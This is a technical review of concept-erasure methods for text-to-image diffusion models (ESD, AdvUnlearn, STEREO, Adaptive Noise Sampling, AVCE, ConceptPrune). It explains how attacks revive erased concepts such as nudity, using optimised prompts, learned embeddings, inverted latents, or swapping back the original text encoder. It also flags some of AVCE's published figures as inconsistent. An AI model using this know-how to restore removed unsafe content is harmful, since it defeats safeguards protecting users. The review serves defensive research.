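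TICoE's advantage also depends on its settings. After erasing "gun", its MCP score was 71% with λ at 0.25, 92% at 0.5 and 79% at 1.0. With 100 reference images instead of 200, it was 75%. The chosen values are the ones that score best on MCP, and the ablation that removes the image representation has no reported MCP score. TICoE preserves related objects very well in this comparison, but the experiments don't show that its use of images is the reason.

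### Reference images at sampling time

Other methods use images while the model generates, without changing its weights. Li, Xu and colleagues added image embeddings to the unwanted-concept prompt in SLD, and nude detections on the I2P prompts fell from 125 to 22.

In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) generate pictures with and without a concept, subtract their CLIP embeddings and cluster the differences. They convert each cluster's centre into a text embedding, then steer image generation away from the one most similar to the user's prompt. The share of images generated from I2P prompts that a detector flagged as inappropriate fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) use example images only to find the region to change, and use text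 embeddings to set the direction of the change.

Whether either method acts still depends on the user's prompt. Kil and colleagues compare the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction with the direction of the unwanted concept. An empty prompt causes no shift, so there is nothing to compare and the defence can't start. Cai and colleagues apply no steering when the prompt resembles none of their clusters, which is probably also true of an empty prompt.

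### Neither method was tested with image inputs

Co-Erasing's tests use prompts and learned embeddings, and TICoE's use only prompts. Neither paper tests whether an image prompt or an inverted latent can recover a concept, so their better results under text don't show resistance to those inputs. Resistance can differ widely between input types. For example, AEGIS resisted nudity prompts well, but *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a 97% success rate for recovering concepts from AEGIS by optimising the initial latent.

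Co-Erasing might offer some protection against image-prompt adapters, because it trains the denoiser with IP-Adapter's layers attached. But the refined embeddings it trains on are averages of text vectors, whereas an attacker would supply the raw image embedding. This would be easy to test, since the training code already includes the adapter.

Protection against inverted latents under the empty prompt seems less likely. Like ESD's loss, both losses do not constrain the unconditional prediction, and VisualErase's ablation showed that training on concept images gives little protection in that case. TICoE trains on noisy concept images, which resemble the latents in image-to-image generation, but it always pairs them with a description of the concept and adds the transformer's output to them. An attacker's latent would have neither the description nor the added output.

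## Does adversarial training help when the weakness is in the noise or the latent?

The erasure methods described so far choose their training inputs without checking which ones still revive the concept. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for an input that still produces the concept and trains the model on it. The technique comes from image classification, where researchers used it to make classifiers resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. In concept erasure, it has made adversarial prompts much less effective. But it protects mainly against the kind of input that the search can vary, and the best-known methods search only over text.

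### The inner search and the outer step

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another:

minimise L_erase(θ, u*) over θ, where u* minimises L_attack(θ, u) over u in U

θ stands for the model's weights, u for the input that the attacker controls, and U for the set of inputs that the search may try. The attack loss is low when u revives the concept. If the two losses are exact opposites, this becomes a min-max problem, in which training minimises the worst result that the search can find. Zhang and colleagues use the more general form in AdvUnlearn, so the search can have a loss of its own:

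L_attack = ‖ε_erased(z_t, c′) − ε_orig(z_t, c)‖²

This loss is lowest for a prompt c′ that makes the erased model behave as the original did when given the concept's name c. In the earlier example, the original model predicts 0.8 for "Van Gogh", and ESD trains the new model to predict −0.4. The attack loss for the name is (−0.4 − 0.8)² = 1.44. If some other embedding still yields 0.7, its loss is 0.01, so the inner search selects it. The outer step trains the model to predict −0.4 for that embedding too, and the next search has to find a different one. No part of this procedure directly changes the unconditional prediction of 0.2.

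The definition doesn't restrict u to text. Kim and Qi write the general attack with both an adversarial latent and an adversarial prompt, chosen to bring the output as close as possible to an image of the erased concept. The input being searched does change the way the search works, though:

| Input | How to search | Main limit or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Try replacement words, or optimise a vector and convert it to words | Words are discrete |
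| Text embedding | Take gradient steps on the vector | The search usually stays near the concept's name |
| Initial noise | Take gradient steps through the whole sampling run, or draw many samples | Long gradients need a lot of memory |
| Inverted latent | Run the sampler backwards from a concept image | The result depends on the current weights |
| Image prompt | Take gradient steps on the image or its embedding | Training needs the adapter attached |

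The outer step also has to change. After a text search, it corrects the conditional prediction for the embedding that the search found, but against an inverted latent with an empty prompt, it must correct the unconditional prediction. Putting the empty prompt into ESD's loss would not do this, because the concept direction is zero when c = ∅. The target would then be the original unconditional prediction, and training would preserve it. The loss needs a target without the concept, such as VisualErase's concept-removed counterparts.

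Inverted latents also become outdated during training, because each outer step changes the predictions used to compute them. In M-ErasureBench, latents computed on the erased model recovered objects from ESD much more often than latents from the unedited model. Training on latents computed once at the start might therefore miss many latents that work on the finished model. Repeating the inversion during training would be more reliable but slower.

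None of the methods below uses inverted latents or image prompts in its inner search. Co-Erasing attaches an image-prompt adapter during training, but it picks images at random rather than searching for the ones that best revive the concept.

### Searching for prompts and embeddings

Zhang and colleagues first added the adversarial search directly to ESD. For nudity, this lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 43% under UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises prompts using the erased model's gradients. But image quality fell, with FID rising from 18.2 to 26.5 (the unedited model scores 16.7). They then added a retention loss on a set of ordinary prompts and trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which gave a better balance between protection and image quality. The resulting encoder also works in other generators that use the same kind of encoder.

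*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) introduced RACE, which trains the denoiser and uses less computation for the search. It adds a perturbation δ to the concept's text embedding and limits every entry of δ to a small range. The search takes several gradient steps on δ at a single timestep, using the ordinary denoising error as its loss. Kim and colleagues first tested this search as an attack on an ESD model trained to forget nudity. A perturbation optimised at one timestep brought the concept back when they used it for the remaining steps. Training against such perturbations lowered the success rate of the leading white-box prompt attack by 30 percentage points.

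RACE uses the perturbed embedding only for the model being trained and keeps the concept's original name in the target. In a direct comparison, using the perturbed embedding in the target as well worsened FID from 25.2 to 33.1 and left slightly more nudity. The original model may not associate the perturbed embedding with the concept, so a target based on it could push the model being trained in an unhelpful direction.

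Saving computation also weakens the search. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared searches of ten optimisation steps on partly erased models. They generated images from the embeddings that each search found and measured their CLIP similarity to the target concept:

| Search | Noise samples used | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
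| Near-complete estimate of the loss | 100 | 26.2 |
| AdvUnlearn's approach | 10 | 25.0 |
| RACE's approach | 1 | 23.8 |
| One sample with a similarity term | 1 | 24.7 |

The similarity term keeps the search close to the concept's meaning in the text encoder, which recovers much of what the single-sample search loses. Yin and colleagues use this term in their method, S-GRACE, which then trains the text encoder to move the embeddings found by the search away from the concept. They report that erasing one concept takes four minutes.

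STEREO alternates between searching for adversarial tokens and erasing what they produce. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands a learned-embedding attack that still works on RACE, although image quality declines.

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) search for a better erasure target as well as an adversarial prompt. This is a different method from the AEGIS that Huang and colleagues compared with SafeGen. Li, Li and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" with ESD strongly changed the model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but had much less effect on "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". They therefore search for an embedding near the centre of this group of meanings and use negative guidance to train the model away from it. Adding this target to AdvUnlearn reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 65% to 6%.

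This version of AEGIS uses no retention data. It penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, and when the retention update conflicts with the erasure update, it removes the conflicting part. This avoids choosing which other concepts to protect, but staying close to the original weights doesn't guarantee that the pictures stay the same.

### How text-based training does under a text-free probe

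Xiang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn and STEREO with text-based attacks and TINA+. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Model | Van Gogh, adversarial prompts | Van Gogh, learned embeddings | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Taylor Swift, TINA+ | Nudity, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96 | 60 | 76 | 100 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 60 | 96 | 39.0 |
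| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 | – | 44.9 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 | 94 | 47.5 |

AdvUnlearn blocks nearly all the adversarial prompts for Van Gogh, but the text-free probe recovers the style almost as often as from the unedited model (68% against 76%, a difference of four pictures out of 50). This is expected, since AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. The edit can still have some effect because the encoder also computes the embedding of the empty prompt, but it doesn't change how the denoiser handles a given latent and embedding. Someone with the weights could also replace the edited encoder with the original, since Stable Diffusion's encoder is a public CLIP model. S-GRACE has the same weakness.

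STEREO gives more protection for Van Gogh, lowering the TINA+ success rate by 30 points. For Taylor Swift, none of the six text-based attacks succeeded against STEREO, but TINA+ succeeded in 94% of attempts. For nudity, the probe recovered the concept slightly more often from AdvUnlearn and STEREO than from the unedited model. The differences were three and six pictures out of 118, too small to show that adversarial training made recovery easier.

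M-ErasureBench showed the same pattern for objects, where *Receler* (2023) resisted adversarial prompts but not inverted latents. Searching more thoroughly for prompts is unlikely to solve this, because it doesn't directly train the unconditional prediction. VisualErase trains that prediction and lowers the TINA+ rates to between 0% and 6% without adversarial search. Training it to erase Van Gogh's style took 14 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with 30 for STEREO.

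The tables contain no results for RACE, S-GRACE or the AEGIS of Li, Li and colleagues. Results can also change greatly between test set-ups. When AdvUnlearn was used to erase nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 65% of attempts in the AEGIS paper and 0.7% in the VisualErase paper. Differences in the judges and in the version of AdvUnlearn each group trained or downloaded may each explain part of this gap.

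### When ordinary noise brings the concept back

An erased concept can return without an attacker. Komaei Koma and colleagues found this by comparing the benchmark's fixed starting noise with 20 random noise samples per prompt. They define re-emergence as how often nudity appears with random noise on prompts that produced none with the fixed noise.

Forget-Me-Not had the highest re-emergence rate of the erasure methods, 55%, but it had erased very little. It still produced nudity in 3,245 of 4,000 images, almost as many as the unedited model, which had a re-emergence rate of 70%. The four methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues set out to improve had lower rates, from 4% for ACE to 25% for EAP, which uses an adversarial search to choose which concepts to preserve.

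The fixed noise doesn't necessarily make a model look safer on average. ESD failed on 14.0% of prompts with the fixed noise and in 12.75% of images with random noise. But testing a prompt with a single noise can't establish that the prompt is safe. ESD's re-emergence rate was 7%. If every prompt that passed had a 7% chance of producing nudity in each image, a user generating 20 images from one of them would see nudity at least once about three times in four. In practice, the chance varies between prompts.

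Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how erasure methods sample noise during training. Once a method has removed the concept from most starting points, most random draws are already safe, and the model learns little from them. They propose Adaptive Noise Sampling, which concentrates training on the draws that still produce the concept.

### How Adaptive Noise Sampling assigns weights

Let A(z_T, c) be a classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the image generated from initial noise z_T and prompt c shows the concept. The method would ideally draw its training noise from a tilted distribution:

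U(z_T | c) = N(z_T; 0, I) A(z_T, c) / Z(c)

N is the usual Gaussian distribution. Z is the average confidence over all Gaussian noise and makes the probabilities sum to one. Noise becomes more likely if it leads to the concept and less likely if it leads to a safe image.

Sampling from U directly is impractical, because evaluating A requires generating a whole image and A changes as the model changes. Importance sampling avoids the problem. It draws noise from the Gaussian as usual and multiplies each training loss by the ratio of the two distributions. The Gaussian terms cancel, leaving the weight

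w = A(z_T, c) / Z(c)

The method estimates Z by averaging over a batch. Suppose four draws have confidences of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Dividing each by their average, 0.25, gives weights of 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The total weight is still 4, but 90% of it goes to the draw that most clearly produced the concept.

Adding a small constant, 0.0001, to the average prevents division by zero and gradually weakens training once the concept is almost gone. If the confidences fall to 0.00009, 0.00001, 0 and 0, the weights become 0.72, 0.08, 0 and 0. Without the constant, the first two would still be 3.6 and 0.4.

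One training step works as follows:

1. Draw 20 initial noises and generate a finished image from each with the current model.
2. Score the images with the classifier and compute the weights.
3. Keep the four images with the highest weights.
4. Add fresh noise to them at random timesteps.
5. Apply the chosen erasure method's own loss to these latents, multiplied by the weights.

The method reweights sampled noise but doesn't use gradients to change the noise so that the concept becomes more likely. It is therefore a softer version of the inner search, because it is limited to the 20 draws it samples.

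### Results on random noise and on attacks

The table shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after adding Adaptive Noise Sampling to each method. The Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk columns give the success rates of the two prompt attacks.

| Method | Images with nudity, out of 4,000 | Re-emergence (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 7 → 2 | 45.7 → 35.6 | 76.4 → 23.3 |
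| ACE | 491 → 60 | 4 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 25 → 10 | 53.1 → 32.4 | 21.7 → 15.6 |
| Receler | 693 → 326 | 12 → 6 | 1.4 → 0.4 | 19.1 → 11.9 |

Failures fell by 61.4% on average across the four methods. Image quality, measured by FID, improved for ESD and Receler but worsened for ACE, from 18.5 to 19.0, and for EAP, from 16.7 to 17.8.

Komaei Koma and colleagues used one nudity detector for training and another for evaluation, so the model couldn't score well just by fooling the detector used in training. Five people also checked 2,000 images per method. They found nudity in 24.0% of ESD's images before the change and 2.8% afterwards, a larger improvement than the evaluation detector measured. For Receler, they found it in 33.0% before and 21.8% afterwards. The evaluation detector flagged only 8% of Receler's images after the change, so it probably missed many that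 contained nudity.

ACE also works with a poor training classifier. When the researchers added heavy noise to the images before scoring them, ACE produced nudity in 254 images, about half its original number.

Part of the improvement may come from the training images rather than the weights. The new procedure generates finished images and adds noise to them again, whereas ESD normally trains on partly denoised latents. The ablation doesn't include a run that uses these re-noised images with equal weights. It does show that a large pool of candidates isn't essential, since ACE's failures fell from 491 to 95 with only four draws per step, all of them kept.

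Gains were smaller on newer generators. With DUO on Stable Diffusion 3, the number of images with nudity fell from 1,245 to 938. With EraseAnything, an erasure method for the FLUX.1 [dev] generator, it fell from 1,002 to 703.

For objects, the main benefit was better retention of the objects that were not erased. Receler's accuracy on other objects rose from 72.5% to 79.9%, while recognition of the erased object rose slightly, from 0.1% to 0.7%. Reported retention also improved for artistic styles, but for nine of ten erased styles, EAP's accuracy on other styles rose by exactly 2.12 percentage points. Separate measurements would normally vary more than this, so the style results need independent confirmation.

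### The cost of sampling, and what it misses

At each training step, the scan generates and scores 20 candidate images, which takes 44 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. To save time, Komaei Koma and colleagues trained ACE for 500 steps instead of 2,000. Total training time still rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes, and the scan took more than six of those hours. With four candidates, the scan takes only 9 seconds per step. Peak memory stays similar because the method computes gradients only for the images it keeps.

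Drawing more samples can't cover every starting point. ACE's 500 steps examine 10,000 initial noises. A kind of noise that occurs once in a thousand draws should turn up about ten times, but one that occurs once in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing. An attacker can compute such a latent directly from a photograph. A check for unusual noise might not catch it, since Komaei Koma and colleagues cite earlier work in which inverted latents that revived erased concepts were about as probable as ordinary samples.

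The tests covered only prompt attacks and random noise, so the effect on inverted latents is unknown. Adaptive Noise Sampling may plausibly give some protection, because the images it selects still show the concept, and training on noisy versions of them covers latents that ordinary erasure may miss. But it keeps the loss of the method it improves. ESD's loss doesn't constrain the unconditional prediction. ACE's loss pulls that prediction towards the concept, so results with ACE could improve on prompted images but get worse under the empty prompt.

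## Can erasure be built around a test of the denoiser itself?

AVCE (Auditing-Aware Unlearning for Verifiable Concept Erasure) is designed around a test that gives the erased model a partly denoised latent showing the concept. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) edit the model's self-attention layers, as well as the layers that take text input, to stop it from completing such latents. They report much better results than earlier methods, but some of the published numbers can't be right.

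### The partial-diffusion audit

The test comes from *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024). The original model starts generating a picture from a prompt that names the concept. After a fraction ψ of the steps, the erased model takes over the latent and finishes the picture with the same prompt. With 100 steps and ψ = 0.25, the original model runs the first 25 steps and the erased model the remaining 75.

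In their examples, *Starry Night* returned from an ESD-x model at ψ = 0.25. Nudity returned from an ESD-u model at ψ = 0.089, after the original model had run only about nine steps. They conclude that these methods separate a concept from its prompts without removing it.

Two scores compare the finished pictures with pictures that each model makes alone. For the Concept Confidence Score (CCS), a classifier learns to tell the original model's pictures from the erased model's. The score is the average probability it gives that a finished picture p belongs with the original model's:

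CCS = average of P(original | p)

A low score means successful erasure. (The printed formula uses one minus this probability, but the paper treats low values as good, which fits only the probability itself.)

The Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares image features f. For erased concepts, the formula measures how similar a finished picture is to a picture u that the erased model made alone:

CRS = average of (2/π) arctan(cos(f(p), f(u)))

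Despite the name, a high score means the concept was not retrieved. The score can't exceed 0.5, because the cosine is at most 1 and arctan(1) is π/4.

Both scores depend on the network that computes them. For ESD and the prompt "Starry Night by Van Gogh", the CCS ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 across three networks. For another Van Gogh prompt, the CRS ranged from 0.03 to 0.37.

### How the AVCE paper changes the audit

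Deng and colleagues instead start from a finished image of the concept. They encode it, add noise up to timestep 600 of 1,000, and let the erased model denoise it under the empty prompt. This image-to-image generation uses no text, so it tests the unconditional prediction directly. They average the scores over six guidance scales, although all six should give the same result under the empty prompt.

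Their retrieval score is harder to interpret. They describe it as the CLIP similarity between the output and the original concept picture. By that description, a high value would mean that the concept had returned, but they treat high values as successful erasure.

The formulas in the earlier paper don't resolve this, because neither can produce all the reported scores. The one for erased concepts gives at most 0.5, but AVCE scores between 0.67 and 0.85. The one for content that should survive gives at least 0.5, but the competing methods score between 0.11 and 0.31. The code may compute something else, but until the researchers clarify this, the confidence score is the more useful of the two.

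### Finding an anchor near the concept's name

AVCE first looks for other text embeddings that evoke the concept. Let c_o be the embedding of its name. Each search changes an embedding c to minimise

‖ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, c_o)‖² − τ‖c − c_o‖ + μ‖ε̃(z_t, c) − ε̃(z_t, c_o)‖²

The first term rewards c for producing the same noise prediction as the name, and the second rewards distance from the name. In the third term, ε̃ is the denoiser with its cross-attention scores fixed to those for c_o, so an embedding can imitate the concept only through the content it adds to the picture, not by changing where the model attends.

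Deng and colleagues run ten searches of 200 steps each per concept. They keep an embedding if its prediction error is less than half that of the empty prompt. They find the main direction u among the differences c − c_o and place the anchor along it, at the largest distance any successful search reached.

Suppose two searches end at (4, 3) and (4, −3) relative to the name. Both points are at distance 5 from the name, and their main direction is (1, 0), so the anchor is at (5, 0). Neither search visited that point. Deng and colleagues call the anchor the weakest point in the neighbourhood, but they don't report testing whether it evokes the concept.

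The search also takes place before any editing, so unlike adversarial training, it can't find weaknesses that AVCE's own edits create.

### Rewriting cross-attention

AVCE next rewrites the cross-attention matrices so that the anchor produces roughly the same response as an empty prompt. For one concept with anchor a and an original matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W_new = (λW₀ + Diag(g) v aᵀ + Σ W₀ r rᵀ)(λI + a aᵀ + 2H + Σ r rᵀ)⁻¹

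Here v is the original response to the empty prompt, and the sums run over embeddings r from 50 neutral prompts, whose responses should stay the same. H is the covariance of the differences found by the searches, and it weakens the response along those directions. The multipliers g, between 0 and 1, are meant to limit the edit to output channels that reliably carry the concept.

Ignoring H, suppose the anchor has length 1 and is perpendicular to the neutral embeddings. Suppose also that one channel originally responds with 0.8 to the anchor and 0.2 to the empty prompt. With λ = 0.1 and g = 1, its new response to the anchor is (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2)/1.1 ≈ 0.25, close to the target of 0.2.

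If g = 0, the response should stay at 0.8, because the channel isn't supposed to change. But the formula gives 0.08/1.1 ≈ 0.07. As printed, the multipliers switch between two ways of suppressing the response and don't protect any channel.

### Shrinking self-attention

Self-attention receives no text, so AVCE uses cross-attention to identify which self-attention features belong to the concept. It runs the denoiser on one latent at timestep 500, once with the concept's name and once with the empty prompt. It gives the highest weights to the positions where the cross-attention output changes most between the two runs. The weighted average of the self-attention input features is the concept's visual direction, v̂.

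For N concepts, Σ is the average of the matrices v̂v̂ᵀ. AVCE then changes the key and value matrices W of each self-attention layer:

W_new = W(I + κΣ)⁻¹

If there is one concept, with a direction of length 1, and κ = 4, then I + κΣ multiplies by 5 along that direction. Its inverse divides by 5, so the layer's response falls to one fifth. Perpendicular directions don't change, but features of another object may overlap with the concept. For example, an input of (0.6, 0.8), with the first coordinate along the concept's direction, now has the effect that (0.12, 0.8) had before.

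This overlap could be large because v̂ is an average of the features themselves, not of how they change when the prompt names the concept, so it also contains whatever most pictures have in common. The cross-attention edit protects neutral prompts from this problem, but the shrinkage does not.

The experiments use κ = 1, which would halve the response along a single direction of length 1. Because Σ is an average, each additional concept weakens the edit. With ten perpendicular directions of length 1, 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, of the response along each would remain. If each direction had length 10 instead, about 9% would remain. Deng and colleagues neither rescale the directions nor report their lengths, so readers can't tell from κ alone how strong the edit is.

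### Refinement that alternates between the two pathways

Because the closed-form edits act on one layer at a time, AVCE then fine-tunes the model for 500 iterations, alternating between cross-attention and self-attention. The cross-attention loss is

L_ca = ‖ε_new(c_o) − ε_orig(∅)‖² + 0.5‖ε_new(c_o) − ε_restored(c_o)‖²

ε_restored is the edited model's prediction with its original cross-attention matrices put back. The first term moves the prediction for the name towards the original unconditional prediction. The second is meant to stop cross-attention from contributing to the concept.

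The two terms can conflict at first. In the running example, the original unconditional prediction is 0.2. If the restored prediction is still 0.8, the loss is lowest at 0.4, a third of the way back to the concept. The conflict ends only when the self-attention updates have lowered the restored prediction to 0.2.

Those updates use

L_sa = ‖ε_restored(c_o) − ε_restored(∅)‖² + 0.5‖ε_restored(a) − ε_restored(∅)‖²

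This loss trains the self-attention layers so that neither the name nor the anchor has any effect, even with the original text layers in place. Both updates also include a retention loss on neutral prompts, weighted by 10.

When erasing several concepts, AVCE trains more often on those with a high self-attention loss. If two concepts have average losses of 3 and 1, it picks them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the gradients for two concepts conflict, it removes the conflicting part, so that progress on one doesn't undo progress on the other.

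### Attack and audit results

The table compares STEREO, which Deng and colleagues treat as the strongest baseline, with AVCE. Each cell gives STEREO's result first. The attack columns show success rates in per cent. P4D is another attack that optimises prompts using the erased model. In the object tests, each method erases ten classes at once.

| Generator and concept | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | CRS | CCS |
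|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, objects | 68.2 / 14.5 | 73.8 / 16.7 | 80.4 / 17.2 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.18 |
| SDXL, nudity | 64.7 / 11.8 | 70.2 / 13.5 | 77.1 / 14.6 | 0.22 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.21 |
| SDXL, styles | – | – | – | 0.22 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.15 |
| Flux, objects | 79.5 / 15.2 | 83.2 / 17.4 | 87.4 / 18.6 | 0.27 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.29 |
| Flux, nudity | 80.2 / 13.4 | 84.1 / 15.1 | 88.7 / 16.5 | 0.26 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.22 |

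According to the abstract, AVCE lowers attack success by a factor of 5.07 and improves audit scores by a factor of 3.84 across Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux. The attack results for SDXL alone give a factor of 4.92. The audit factor matches the ratio of average retrieval scores on SDXL alone, and the same calculation on Flux gives 2.7. Since it isn't clear what the retrieval score measures, we can't infer much from either ratio about how completely AVCE removes a concept.

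On ordinary prompts for the ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased class in 87.23% of images from the unedited SDXL model and 8.15% after AVCE. For Flux, the rate fell from 89.45% to 16.32%. On the I2P prompts, AVCE reduced nudity detections on SDXL from 694 to 77, while the next best method reduced them to 236.

For five artists' styles, the CLIP similarity between the generated images and prompts naming the artist fell from 31.48 to 24.37, and no other method got below 29.38. This score also falls if an image no longer shows the rest of the prompt, so some of the drop may not come from erasing the style.

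Deng and colleagues also erased 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts at once. Their curves show that AVCE's performance declines much less than the baselines' as the number grows. They report that erasing 20 concepts from SDXL takes 16.86 minutes, compared with 15.05 for one. But with ten searches of 200 steps per concept, the other 19 concepts would need 38,000 more search steps, which can't plausibly fit into less than two extra minutes, so the reported times probably leave out the searches.

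### Identical scores for two different generators

The object results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 cast doubt on the whole comparison. Eight of the ten models in that table, including AVCE and the unedited model, have the same CLIP score and FID as in the SDXL table, to two decimal places. The unedited model, ESD, SPM and MACE also have the same recognition rates for the erased objects. The rates for STEREO, AdvUnlearn and AVCE differ between the tables by exactly 30, 20 and 4 percentage points.

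Separate experiments on two generators wouldn't produce this pattern. At least one of the tables probably contains copied or placeholder values, but readers can't tell which from the paper. AVCE's 4.15% recognition rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the SDXL object results are unreliable until the researchers correct or explain them.

### Image quality

The image quality results for objects have the same problem. In both tables, AVCE has an FID of 14.87 and a CLIP score of 30.58, against 11.92 and 31.62 for the unedited model. The separate figures for the SDXL style experiment show a similar loss, with FID rising from 11.78 to 14.72 and the CLIP score falling from 31.74 to 30.70. On Flux, FID rises from 11.05 to 13.92 after object erasure.

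On these figures, AVCE loses about as much quality as most other methods. UCE and RECE do worse, breaking SDXL when they erase ten objects and raising FID above 35. Deng and colleagues report no FID or CLIP score after erasing nudity, and they don't test how well AVCE preserves objects that resemble the erased ones. Such tests would be especially useful because the shrinkage can weaken any feature that overlaps with the concept.

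### What happened to the shrinkage on Flux?

Deng and colleagues define the shrinkage for the self-attention layers of a U-Net and find each visual direction by pairing one of these layers with a cross-attention layer. Flux has no such pairs because its transformer passes text and image tokens through the same attention layers. They don't explain which matrices they edited in Flux or how they found the visual directions there.

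The edit could shrink only the matrices that process image tokens, but in layers where text and image tokens share matrices, it would also change how the model processes prompts. The refinement raises the same question, since it depends on restoring the text layers while leaving self-attention edited. Without these details, other researchers can't reproduce the Flux results from the paper.

### Does AVCE train on its own test?

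Deng and colleagues say they use the audit's signal for both erasure and evaluation. A good audit score could therefore mean only that AVCE has learned to pass this audit. For example, the visual directions come from timestep 500, which is on the path the audit follows from timestep 600.

The training losses overlap with the audit less than this description suggests, because training never gives the model a partly denoised latent or uses either score. The losses mostly make the concept's name behave like an empty prompt. But even with an empty prompt, the original model completes a latent that shows the concept, and AVCE, unlike VisualErase, has no loss term to change that.

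The large gain on the audit must therefore come from the shrinkage or from side effects of the fine-tuning. The paper has no ablation that separates the two. It says that the closed-form edits alone remove much of the concept, but the evidence it cites is in a Section 4.5 that does not exist.

The three prompt attacks provide a partly independent check, since AVCE doesn't train on them, but they all work through text. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D also search on the edited model, so they can find weaknesses that the edit introduced.

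An independent check for latents would need a probe that was not used in the design, such as Xiang and colleagues' TINA+, and a judge trained separately from the erased models. A judge trained to distinguish the original model's pictures from AVCE's might detect a general change in image quality instead of the missing concept.

The test would also need controls. Deng and colleagues report no audit scores for the unedited model, so we don't know what score would indicate a complete failure to erase. A model trained without any pictures of the concept would show what score to expect when the concept was never learned. If that model also completed the noisy latents, a high confidence score for ESD or STEREO wouldn't prove that those models still store the concept.

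The paper doesn't include an independent latent probe or these controls. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a single audit and that other probes might find traces it misses. They also didn't test attacks designed around the anchor or try to restore a concept by fine-tuning.

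## Can the concept be removed by deleting neurons or internal features?

Text prompts, image prompts and inverted latents all pass through the same denoiser. If a few identifiable neurons in the denoiser produced the concept, deleting them should remove it whatever the input. Pruning methods try this by setting individual weights to zero. Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activations as a few active features. They then suppress the features that carry the concept.

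The difficulty is finding the right neurons or features to delete. Researchers usually look for them by comparing activations on prompts that describe the concept with activations on prompts that don't. This could miss neurons or features that matter only when the concept comes from an image.

### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, delete weights from the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. These layers follow the attention layers and process each position in the image separately. From an input z, such a layer computes hidden activations h = σ(W₁z), where σ is a nonlinear function, and then the output W₂h. ConceptPrune changes only W₂:

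1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat".
2. Run the model on both sets with the same initial noise and record the hidden activations.
3. Score each weight W_ij as |W_ij| × ‖h_j‖, where ‖h_j‖ measures the size of hidden activation j over a whole set of prompts.
4. In each row of W₂, find the highest-scoring few per cent of weights for the concept prompts. Mark those that score higher there than on the reference prompts.
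5. Do this for about the first 10 of 50 sampling steps, and set every weight marked at any step to zero.

For example, suppose a row has weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the hidden activations have sizes 2, 10 and 4 on the Van Gogh prompts and 3, 4 and 4 on the reference prompts. The scores are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.4 on the Van Gogh prompts and 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 on the reference prompts. If the method considers the two highest-scoring weights, it keeps the first, because that weight scores higher on the reference prompts, and deletes the second.

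Chavhan and colleagues delete individual weights, although they call them "skilled neurons". A hidden unit can therefore lose its effect on one output and keep its effect on others. The deleted weights make up less than 3% of the pruned matrices and about 0.12% of the whole model.

### ConceptPrune's results

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the pruned model produced nudity for 47, 94% fewer than the original model's 796. Gandikota and colleagues reported the same count of 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the baseline may come from a different version than the pruned model. When ConceptPrune erased one of ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average and the other nine in 80.4%. UCE did about as well, with 2.7% and 80.2%.

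Resistance to attack varied more by concept. The table gives success rates in per cent for UnlearnDiffAtk's optimised prompts.

| Method | Van Gogh | Parachute | Tench | Church | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32 | 54 | 36 | 60 | 76 |
| UCE | 94 | 43 | 22 | 68 | 93 |
| ConceptPrune | 2 | 34 | 10 | 22 | 65 |

ConceptPrune does best on every concept, but the attack still recovers nudity about two-thirds of the time. The remaining weights can evidently still produce nudity when given the right prompt.

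Pruning also damages related content. Erasing the English springer also removed a few other dog breeds. In a separate experiment, Chavhan and colleagues deleted "male" or "female" weights to change the gender of people in pictures, and sometimes the person disappeared. After style erasure, FID on everyday captions rose from 14.5 to 16.9, compared with 15.9 for ESD.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

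A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so deleting it can harm more than the target concept. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these mixed signals. For an activation x, a common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

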